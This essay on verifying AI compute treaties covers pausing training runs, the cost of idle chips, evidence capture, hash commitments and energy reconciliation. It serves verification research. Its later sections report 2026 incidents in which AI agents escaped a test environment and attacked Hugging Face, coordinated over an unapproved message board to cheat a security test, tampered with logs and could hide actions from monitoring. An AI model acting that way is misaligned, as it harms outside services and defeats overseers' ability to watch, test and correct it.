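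Pausing a job safely takes more than cancelling it. By default, Slurm and Kubernetes both give a program 30 seconds between asking it to stop and killing it. The example run could need up to 32.8 seconds: up to 4.8 to finish its current step and 28 to write 2.8 TB at 100 GB a second. An ordinary cancellation could therefore kill the program before it finished saving, and some programs don't save at all when they get the request. The engineers need to trigger the save themselves and check that the file loads before they stop the job.

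When Slurm suspends a job, it stops the programs but leaves them and the weights in memory. Kubernetes deletes the job's pods instead, so an order to "suspend the job" could preserve the memory on one cluster and wipe it on another.

Stopping all training makes sense when inspectors suspect a hidden run but can't tell which job it is. To make sure training has stopped, they could restrict the network. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. This setup is enough for text inference, but the links between groups are too slow for pooling corrections across the cluster. The example model's 16-bit weights take 0.4 TB, so they fit in a single eight-chip server and customers would still get answers. A group of 128 H100s alone, at 40% utilization, would need about 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

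An order to stop training also has to specify whether inference that feeds into training may continue. If the operator is allowed to keep generating answers for reinforcement learning, it can stockpile them and resume updating the model later.

Powering down a site is rarely a good idea. Running servers often hold the keys to their encrypted drives in memory, and someone has to supply those keys again after a restart. An operator with something to hide could claim to have lost them. A shutdown may also switch off the sensors and cameras that inspectors want to keep running. Its one advantage is that it stops everything at once, so it could be justified if someone is already erasing the drives and nobody can stop the program doing it.

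### What an idle chip costs

The rent that someone else would pay is a good first measure of what an idle chip costs. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, halting the example cluster costs

10,000 × 24 × $2.50 = $600,000 a day,

and halting 100,000 chips costs $6 million a day.

Actual prices in late 2026 were somewhat higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 from an index of transactions in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those prices, the example would come to about $660,000 or $850,000 a day.

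Rents can also change quickly. The H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month, and Nvidia's newer B200 for $6.75, according to figures from the computing marketplace Ornn cited in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). At $6.75 an hour, halting 100,000 B200s would cost $16.2 million a day. The posted prices tracked in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* were lower in November, with a median of $5.45 for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for a group that includes the H100 and several cheaper models.

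Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays $1.25 billion a month, or about $42 million a day, for exclusive use of the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, according to a SpaceX filing cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The site has more than 220,000 GPUs, so the rent comes to a little under $8 per GPU-hour.

Depreciation gives a much lower figure. At the rough price of $400,000 for an eight-chip server, the example cluster's servers cost $500 million. Spread evenly over six years, that is

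$500 million ÷ 2,190 days ≈ $228,000 a day.

Depreciation covers only the purchase price of the hardware. Rent also pays for the building, electricity, network and staff, and for the landlord's profit, which grows when chips are scarce. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* summarizes an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found rents 9% to 143% above what they would have been with a straight-line decline over six years. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has some interest in good news about chip values. An operator claiming compensation shouldn't add depreciation to rent, because the rent already covers the cost of buying the chips.

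Lost revenue may be higher or lower than either figure. Anthropic's sales give a rough idea of the relationship:

- Revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).
- The third quarter accounted for $16.8 billion of that, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which leaves $16.4 billion for the first half.
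- Spending on computing in the first half exceeded the $7.3 billion that Anthropic spent in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes.

Revenue was therefore at most about $2.25 for each dollar spent on computing. At that average, shutting down the whole example cluster could cost up to $1.35 million a day in sales. In 2025, though, Anthropic took in only $4.6 billion, or 63 cents for each dollar spent on computing.

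Halting only training loses no sales that day, because customers keep using the existing models. It loses sales later if it delays the next model. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, each day of delay would cost about $18 million, based on the third quarter's average revenue of $183 million a day. That is three times the daily rent on 100,000 H100s at the assumed price. The loss would probably be smaller, because some customers would just buy later.

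Who bears the loss depends on the contracts. Most of Anthropic's cloud agreements are noncancelable, and it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to the same article. Under terms like these, a customer might have to keep paying rent for halted chips unless the contract makes an exception for government orders. The savings on electricity are small. If the example cluster's power falls from 13 MW to 3 MW, it saves 240 MWh a day, worth about $17,000 at $70 per MWh.

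### Stopping and starting again

A job that saves just before it stops loses almost no work. If the example run, which saves hourly, stopped abruptly, it would lose half an hour of work on average. That is 5,000 GPU-hours, or $12,500 at the assumed rent, and the worst case is twice as much.

Large training runs break down so often that operators have made restarting routine. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, the source of the GPU failure figures given earlier, lists 466 interruptions of all kinds in 54 days, or one about every 2.8 hours. Meta planned 47 of them, almost one a day, for maintenance or changes to the run. It still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. If that figure holds for the same 54 days, the average interruption took up less than 17 minutes, including the lost work and the restart.

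Recovery has since become faster. ByteDance's engineers reported in 2025 that a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs had spent 97% of its time training productively. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a system that continues with fewer chips after a local failure. The system loses tens of seconds, instead of the ten minutes or more it would lose waiting for replacement machines.

That ability could also help inspectors. The example cluster trains 125 copies of the model, each on 80 chips. If the software can continue with 124 copies, the operator could set one aside with its memory intact. Leaving those 80 chips idle would cost $4,800 a day. The copy would hold all the weights but perhaps only part of the optimizer state, which training software often divides among the copies.

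A long halt is harder to recover from than a short one. Parts cool and contract, then heat up and expand when the work resumes, which can finish off a weak connection. Power supplies and drives sometimes fail when someone switches them back on. Even if each of the 1,250 servers has a 99.9% chance of returning in working order, the chance that all of them do is only

0.999^1,250 ≈ 29%.

The operator will therefore probably need spares, and time to find the faulty machines. Meta's 2022 account of its OPT-175B model describes the usual routine after a hardware failure, in which engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the bad ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They did this at least 35 times in about two months, on only 992 chips.

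If a full shutdown of the example site took 12 hours to reverse, the restart would cost $300,000 in rent, far more than the cost of the work lost since the last save. Almost all of the cost of a planned pause comes from idle chip time.

### When tens of megawatts disappear at once

Stopping the example run cuts the site's demand by about 10 MW within seconds, and stopping a run on 100,000 similar chips would cut it by about 100 MW. Grid operators have to balance supply and demand from moment to moment, and a sudden drop in demand raises voltage and frequency until generators and control equipment respond.

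Meta's Llama 3 report says that power swings of tens of megawatts stretch the limits of the grid. These swings also happen whenever a large run crashes, so a utility that serves such a site already has to cope with them, and pausing one job adds little new risk.

Several sites shutting down together would be a bigger problem. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to their backup supplies, and the grid lost around 1,500 MW of demand almost at once. Voltage rose and grid operators had to bring it down, according to a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. No blackout followed. A treaty body that ordered an abrupt halt at many sites in one region could cause a similar event. An abrupt halt is also riskier at a site that runs on its own gas turbines, because it has no large grid to absorb the drop in demand.

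The remedy is to stop the jobs gradually. If the operator reduces the load over ten minutes, the example cluster's demand falls by only 1 MW a minute. The operator should warn the utility first and bring the servers back in groups. Inspectors have little reason to object to a gradual stop, since the job will already have saved its checkpoint.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 without an outside order. OpenAI's first pause followed a July incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

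OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a selective halt. The company immediately paused inference by its most advanced models in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed those workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August.

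The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal inference of its frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI kept its computers busy during the pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it spent a vast amount of computing power on having AI agents look for weaknesses in its training environments. When training resumed, the models no longer had internet access.

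Anthropic's pause was also partial. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests, briefly paused internal ones, and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitoring program. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that the company had earlier said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed.

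Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing revealed a longer delay in October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the company put off pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month because it wanted better protection against theft of the weights. If the run hadn't started, the delay would not have lost any unsaved work or required restarting any machines.

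Neither company gives a dollar cost in these accounts. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and let competitors get ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also says that the company's safety requirements slow releases. At the assumed rent, 11 idle days on 100,000 chips would cost $66 million, but OpenAI's chips weren't all idle.

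An imposed halt would probably cost more per chip than a voluntary one. A company that pauses voluntarily chooses when to stop, saves its work and runs other work on the chips. Under an inspection order, new work could overwrite evidence, so the chips might have to stand idle until someone had copied the evidence. A company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume. OpenAI restarted once it was satisfied with its own repairs, but a suspected treaty violator would have to wait until a rival government was satisfied.

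The pauses show that large AI companies can stop part of their training for weeks and recover. They are weaker evidence of what a company would do under suspicion, since neither company had much to gain from hiding what its chips had been doing. A voluntary pause also doesn't preserve records, because Prometheus would go on deleting its old measurements while the training chips did something else.

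### Should the suspected job keep running?

The most direct argument for a halt is that the violation may still be going on. In the 24 hours that Article X allows before access, the example cluster does another 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the treaty limit.

The effect of a halt depends on its timing. After 48 hours, the example run has used about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and stopping it then would prevent the violation. After 15 days, the run has used five times the limit, and another day adds only 7% to the total. A halt on the last day might keep the operator from finishing the model, but a checkpoint from the day before would be nearly as good. The operator could also finish the training at another site unless it is prevented from copying that checkpoint.

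A running job also keeps overwriting evidence, both in chip memory and in logs with a size limit. Suspending deletion and adding storage would prevent much of this loss, and a halt would not save records that expire with age. A dishonest operator could use the running chips to produce false evidence, which is a harder problem. It might train a harmless model and present its checkpoints as the product of the suspected run. With only a day, the operator would struggle to fake a month of training convincingly, but it could well make the record of the last few days unreliable.

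Letting the job run allows inspectors to measure it. The scheduler's record of job 48211 doesn't show whether the job broke the limit, but inspectors watching it live could count the tokens it processes per second and compare that rate with its power use and network traffic. If the job has stopped, inspectors can still restart it from a checkpoint under supervision. Each hour of this costs $25,000 in rent on the example cluster, and inspectors would have to make sure that the operator hadn't changed the program.

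For the first day, though, there may be no inspectors. Under the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the team, so the inspected country could delay it. Until the team arrives, jobs "running under observation" are observed only by the meters and remote monitoring already in place. Even good monitoring can miss things. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't checked the fixes.

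The strongest reason not to halt jobs automatically is that the accusation may be false or made in bad faith. Under the draft, a country may face up to 20 challenge inspections a year. If each one stopped a 100,000-chip site for a week, the rent alone would come to $840 million a year, and a rival might value the delay to the country's AI companies at even more than that. The treaty could require an accuser to pay for the idle time if the inspection finds nothing. That would discourage frivolous requests, but it might also discourage poorer countries from making justified ones.

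As a compromise, a treaty could let a suspected job continue for a fixed period after the request, then require a pause unless the operator has shown that the run will stay within the limit. Under OpenAI's similar monitoring rule, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. Thirty minutes would be far too short to check a month of training, but 12 hours might be enough to hand over a recent checkpoint and token counts for a first look. The example cluster would do another 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. The deadline would have to be shorter for larger clusters, because 100,000 chips can reach the limit from zero in seven hours.

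The operator should save and pause immediately, rather than wait for the deadline, if the known chips could take the run over the limit or complete it before anyone can get in. It should do the same if it can't show that deletion has stopped, or if logs begin to disappear after the request. But when the suspected run is already far past the limit and has weeks left, a few more hours of training matter much less than getting a good copy of what is in memory.

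## How could the records be captured and checked for gaps?

After an inspection request, somebody has to collect other records as well as the weights in chip memory, and the shortest-lived must come first. RFC 3227, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2002 guidelines for collecting evidence from hacked computers, calls this the order of volatility. Its list starts with the processor's registers, followed by main memory, temporary files, disks, logs on other machines and archive tapes.

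The principle applies to a data center, but the list needs changing. Nobody could copy the registers of 10,000 AI chips, which change billions of times a second, and nobody would learn much from them. Logs on other machines come late in the list, but Kubernetes events last only an hour, while a checkpoint on disk may last five hours. Sorting the records by their actual retention periods makes more sense. The guidelines also assume that the investigator is working for the computer's owner, but under the draft treaties, the suspected operator would probably do the first day's collecting alone.

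For the example run, the sequence might look like this.

| When | Step | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 minutes | Switch off the deletion of checkpoints and keys | The oldest hourly save |
| | Export Slurm's list of active jobs | Details of jobs that ended in the last 300 seconds |
| | Force a checkpoint | The current weights and optimizer state |
| First hour | Export Kubernetes events and finished Jobs | The last hour of events |
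| | Read the chips' energy counters and the network port counters | Totals that a restart would erase |
| | Fingerprint the accounting database and asset register | Proof of any later edit |
| | Notify the utility, cloud provider and other outside holders | Their detailed readings and account data |
| First day | Export building histories and the metrics database | The oldest readings, which software is about to delete |
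| | Copy system logs, flow records and camera footage | The same |
| | Record the error of each clock | The means to line the records up |
| First week | Copy configuration files, code and the full accounting database | Little, unless someone tampers with them |

In the first five minutes, engineers would have to switch off deletion before forcing a save. Otherwise, the training program would delete the oldest of its five checkpoints to make room for the new one.

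Switching off deletion doesn't preserve every record. Kubernetes sets an event's expiry time when it records the event, so extending the limit protects only new events, and engineers have to export the old ones. Some programs read their settings only when they start, and a restart can erase whatever they hold in memory, so engineers should export that data before changing the settings.

Records that are easy to alter should come early in the capture order, even if they would otherwise last for years. Slurm's accounting database is not at risk of routine deletion, but an administrator could rewrite it in an afternoon. It is a few gigabytes in size, so fingerprinting it takes seconds.

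Several other rules in RFC 3227 also suit an AI data center. Investigators should finish collecting before they shut a machine down, run their tools from protected media because the machine's own programs may give false results, and leave analysis until later. RFC 3227 also warns that cutting a machine off from the network can trigger a program that wipes the evidence. Inspectors should weigh that risk before disconnecting the site's outside link to stop anyone from sending the model abroad.

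### Fingerprints first, copies second

A hash commitment is a short fingerprint of a file, usually 32 bytes, that the operator hands over while keeping the file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

Fingerprinting is much faster than copying. Each of the 1,250 servers holds 2.24 GB of the example checkpoint. Working in parallel at about 1 GB a second each, they could fingerprint the whole checkpoint in two or three seconds. Copying the same 2.8 TB to a single LTO-9 tape drive, which writes about 400 MB a second, takes nearly two hours. If the treaty body already has the fingerprints, it can detect any change made during the copying.

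The copies should go to write-once storage, which accepts new data but refuses to change or delete it for a set period. Over the first day, the example site might have to copy the following:

- the five existing checkpoints, 14 TB;
- a day of new hourly saves, 67 TB;
- the metrics database, 0.5 TB;
- the journals of 1,250 servers, up to 5 TB.

That makes about 87 TB, which fits on five write-once LTO-9 cartridges of 18 TB each. Cloud services sell equivalent write-once storage. Amazon's strictest setting stops even the account's owner from deleting a file before its lock expires, although closing the whole account still deletes it. Tapes can also burn. Since write-once storage prevents edits better than it prevents destruction, it would be wise to keep a second copy in a separate room under the inspectors' seal.

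### Making the clocks agree

Inspectors can compare records from different systems only if they know how far apart the clocks are. Suppose the scheduler uses universal time and the building controllers use a local time one hour ahead of it. The chips will seem to sit idle for the first hour of job 48211 and to keep running for an hour after it ends. An inspector who missed the offset would find 10,000 GPU-hours of apparently unlogged work. A change to summer time in the middle of the run could produce the same error for only some of the jobs.

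RFC 3227 tells investigators to note the difference between each system's clock and universal time. An engineer can read the system's clock and a satellite-synchronized clock at the same moment, then repeat the comparison a few days later to measure drift. Servers normally correct their clocks over the network and stay within a fraction of a second. An old building controller's clock may be minutes off, which would make its timestamps useless for matching 4.8-second training steps but would hardly affect a monthly total.

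Breakdowns are useful for checking the clocks behind past records. When a server failed at 23:27 on 4 March, the job ended, the power fell and the back-end traffic stopped almost together. If the power history shows the drop at 23:31, the clock used for that history was probably about four minutes fast that night. With several breakdowns, the inspector can check whether the error stayed the same throughout the month.

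### Custody when neither side trusts the other

The operator won't let a rival government take its model, and the inspectors won't rely on files the operator could have edited. Hash commitments let the files stay under seal in the operator's building, with only a random sample opened later.

Job records are short and predictable, so an inspector who knew every field of a record except the account name could try likely names until the fingerprint matched. To prevent this, the operator adds a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it and reveals the number only if it has to open that record.

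The size of each fingerprinted piece also matters. If the operator fingerprints the whole accounting database as one file, it has to reveal the whole database to prove a single entry. It can instead fingerprint each entry, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and repeat until only one remains. The inspectors receive only that last fingerprint, which is 32 bytes even for a million entries. The operator can later prove that an entry was among the million by showing the entry, its random number and about 20 intermediate fingerprints.

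Cankaya describes how the opening could work in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI. The network taps in this design send fingerprints of the site's traffic to both sides. The operator recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the inspectors' device isn't sending out anything else. It also keeps a list of what each stretch of traffic supposedly contained. An audit then takes place in an isolated room inside the data center:

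1. The inspectors choose fingerprints at random and send their choice into the room over a one-way link.
2. The operator loads the matching data, along with the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. Each side has its own trusted computer in the room. Both computers check the data against the fingerprints, rerun the work and test it against the treaty's rules.
4. If the computers agree, a short result leaves the room. If everything is in order, this may be only the list of fingerprints checked.

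Each side uses its own computer because neither can be sure that the other's chips are trustworthy. Cankaya quotes a review of nuclear verification that found no accepted way to prove an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. The inspectors' computer could leak secrets through the exact timing of its answers, so the operator's equipment receives each result and sends it on at a different time. The inspectors get a copy of what the operator sent so they can check that nobody changed the result.

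The operator fails the audit outright if it can't produce the data behind a fingerprint or produces data that doesn't match. If a rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive checks, which must end by attributing the mismatch to error or malice. The draft leaves open how that investigation would work and who would carry it out.

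The design also leaves out how to install the system securely, and it assumes that guards and sensors will prevent tampering afterwards. Cankaya presents it for other experts to criticize before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Most sites would also have no taps in place if a freeze came suddenly. The room, the two computers and the random selection could still work with ordinary logs and checkpoints, but the operator's own software would have produced those files.

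### An unchanged file can still be false

A commitment proves that a file hasn't changed since someone fingerprinted it, but not that its contents were true. If an operator falsifies a job record at noon and fingerprints the database at one o'clock, the false record will pass every later check against that fingerprint.

Even the H100 AI chip has no built-in way to seal its logs, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*.

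Handing over fingerprints of its records early forces the operator to settle on its account before it knows what other evidence the inspectors have. If the utility's readings arrive three days later and contradict the scheduler's records, the operator can't add a job to those records undetected to explain the readings. The inspectors should therefore not show the operator any outside records until they have its fingerprints.

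They can then look for gaps. Slurm normally numbers jobs in sequence, so a missing block of numbers around 48211 may mean someone removed records. The training output should resume from the step saved in the previous job's last checkpoint. A metrics database that collects a reading every 15 seconds should have 5,760 readings a day from each sensor. All these gaps can have innocent causes. For example, Slurm uses extra numbers for some multi-part jobs, and sensors sometimes fail. A gap that appears in several systems at the same time deserves more attention.

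### A worked reconciliation

An operator that never recorded a job leaves no gap in the numbering, but the job still uses electricity. Suppose the example cluster's scheduler shows 4.0 million GPU-hours for the month, out of a possible 7.2 million, and the utility's meter shows 9.0 GWh. Assume that each chip, with its share of the rest of the site, draws 1.3 kW when busy and 0.4 kW when idle. The logs then explain

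4.0 million × 1.3 kW = 5.20 GWh for the busy hours,

3.2 million × 0.4 kW = 1.28 GWh for the idle hours,

or about 6.5 GWh in total. That leaves 2.52 GWh. A chip that was busy when the scheduler showed it idle would have used an extra 0.9 kWh each hour, so the remaining energy implies

2.52 million kWh ÷ 0.9 kWh = 2.8 million unlogged GPU-hours.

At 40% utilization, that much computing comes to

2.8 million × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP,

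four times the limit in the draft treaties, if all of it went into one training run.

The answer depends on the assumptions, some much more than others. The next table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Unlogged GPU-hours | FLOP at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.80 million | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| Idle chips draw 0.3 kW | 2.84 million | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| Idle chips draw 0.5 kW | 2.75 million | 4.0 × 10^24 |
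| Busy chips draw 1.25 kW | 3.20 million | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Busy chips draw 1.5 kW | 1.56 million | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Meter counts 5% of energy from elsewhere | 2.30 million | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Idle power hardly matters here because the meter reading implies that nearly all the chips were busy, but the estimate of busy power matters a great deal. Busy power can't be much below 1.25 kW per chip, because the site then couldn't have used 9.0 GWh even with every chip running all month. It would have to be 1.93 kW to explain the whole discrepancy, which is hard to believe for this hardware unless the building's cooling is very inefficient.

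Errors can also add up. If busy chips drew 1.5 kW, 5% of the energy went elsewhere and utilization was only 30%, the unlogged work would come to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, barely over the limit. An inspector should therefore measure the power figures on site, first while a known job runs and then with a few racks left idle. Taking the idle figure from old records would be risky, because hidden work during supposedly idle hours would inflate it.

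More detailed measurements could reduce the uncertainty about utilization. *FLOP Around and Find Out* describes an estimator that uses chip power, memory activity and traffic between chips to calculate the size of a training run. Its median error was 10.4% on runs that weren't used to develop it. The experiment also tested workloads designed to mislead the estimator. The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single case understated the computation by 41%. With that error, an estimate of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP could represent a run of 6.8 × 10^24.

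### What else could have used the electricity

The reconciliation shows that chips were probably busy, but not that they were training. Over a 30-day month, 2.8 million GPU-hours equals about 3,900 chips working around the clock. The operator might have set those chips aside for a chatbot that runs outside the scheduler. If so, the inference service's logs should contain enough requests to keep them busy, and the answers should be visible leaving the network's edge.

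The scheduler's total may also be too low because the query missed a restarted job's earlier attempts or because the database failed. The inspector should rule out both before accusing anyone. Engineers may have been testing new servers or running filler programs that keep power draw steady. The meter might also cover a second building, where a constant load of 3.5 MW would account for the whole difference.

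Comparing the records hour by hour can distinguish between some of these explanations. If the extra energy appears only when the scheduler shows large training jobs, the inspector may have underestimated busy power. If the site drew 13 MW for nearly 12 days while the scheduler showed no jobs, a bad estimate of busy power can't be the reason. The inspector would then check the back-end port counters from those days for signs of training.

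### Could an audit get the error down to 6%?

Dean and Larsen, who proposed the workload database for AI companies, argue that an audit could limit the error in a company's account of its computing to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. This figure assumes that the company has logged all its work as it happened, that an independent auditor can check the log, and that there are measures beyond their basic scheme of logging and classifying workloads. They consider the basic scheme too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development.

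In the example month, 6% of the cluster's capacity would be 432,000 GPU-hours, or 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization, which is below the treaty limit. For a company with ten such clusters, the same percentage would be 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP, enough for a forbidden run. An error rate low enough for measuring how a company divides its computing may therefore be too high for enforcing a fixed limit on a single run.

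The 6% is also an estimate reached by argument, for a system that doesn't exist yet. Dean and Larsen published their proposal quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail". An inspector who has to reconstruct a month from whatever survived a freeze should expect a larger error. In the worked example, the unexplained work is 39% of capacity, so the inspector would have good reason to investigate even if the error were several times 6%.

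### What the Hugging Face investigators could see

The outside investigations of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face show how much people can reconstruct from good records. The investigators studied the behavior of AI agents, not the size of a training run, and OpenAI invited them in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research learned during six days on OpenAI's premises.

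Greenblatt (2026) summarizes findings drawn from the agents' transcripts and messages. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, found a way to use a shared message board that nobody had approved. Within four hours they had a method of cheating on the security test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Records of which machines ran, and for how long, would not have shown why the attack happened.

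The victim, Hugging Face, also had logs outside OpenAI's control, and its staff used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. A treaty inspector would hope for similar records from a utility or the recipient of a checkpoint.

The main weakness was that OpenAI decided what the outside investigators would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The web version of the report by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods end before OpenAI's response to the attack. The investigators state that OpenAI made no other redactions important to their conclusions beyond those noted in the report. That is reassuring about the material they saw, but readers still can't know what an unrestricted search would have found.

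A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticized these terms and called for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. Treaty inspectors would at least need to choose the dates themselves and see a list of all existing records, including those they may not open.

Greenblatt also reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. An operator with honest managers may therefore still lose evidence, because AI agents working in the cluster have access to its record storage. Write-once copies need to be stored where neither the agents nor the administrators can access them.

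### Should logging start before anyone asks?

A freeze can't recover what software has already deleted, such as the first half of the example run's metrics. Continuous logging would avoid this by keeping and fingerprinting records from the start, at every site the treaty covers.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose fingerprinting all the data that enters or leaves a data center, so that an auditor can demand the originals afterwards. This makes it riskier to delete data, because the operator has to explain why it can't produce something it once fingerprinted. Without the fingerprints, an inspector may never learn that a file existed. Inspectors can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheat would have to guess what future software might detect.

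Continuous records also help innocent operators, who can clear themselves of an accusation without searching for a month of logs. Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI development, short of switching off the chips, needs regular verified accounts of how companies use those chips. Restrictions on training do little if a company can move the training to chips that nobody is checking.

However, all the participants have to accept the system before there is any suspicion, and much of the equipment isn't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if a treaty halted training now, countries would probably have to close their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Cankaya's design would have to screen millions of workloads a day, so even a tiny rate of false alarms could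 keep investigators busy. A freeze, by contrast, can start with an order and a site's existing software.

Continuous logging seems the better system where countries will accept it, and part of it could start without new equipment. Each site could combine the fingerprints of its existing logs into one 32-byte value every day and send it to the treaty body. A year of these values would take up less than 12 KB and reveal nothing about the work. The values wouldn't show whether the logs were accurate when recorded, but inspectors could use them to detect later changes, such as an operator altering its March logs in April. Inspectors would still need the logs themselves, so a site that deletes its metrics after 15 days would have to keep them longer, or the freeze would have to start before they were deleted.
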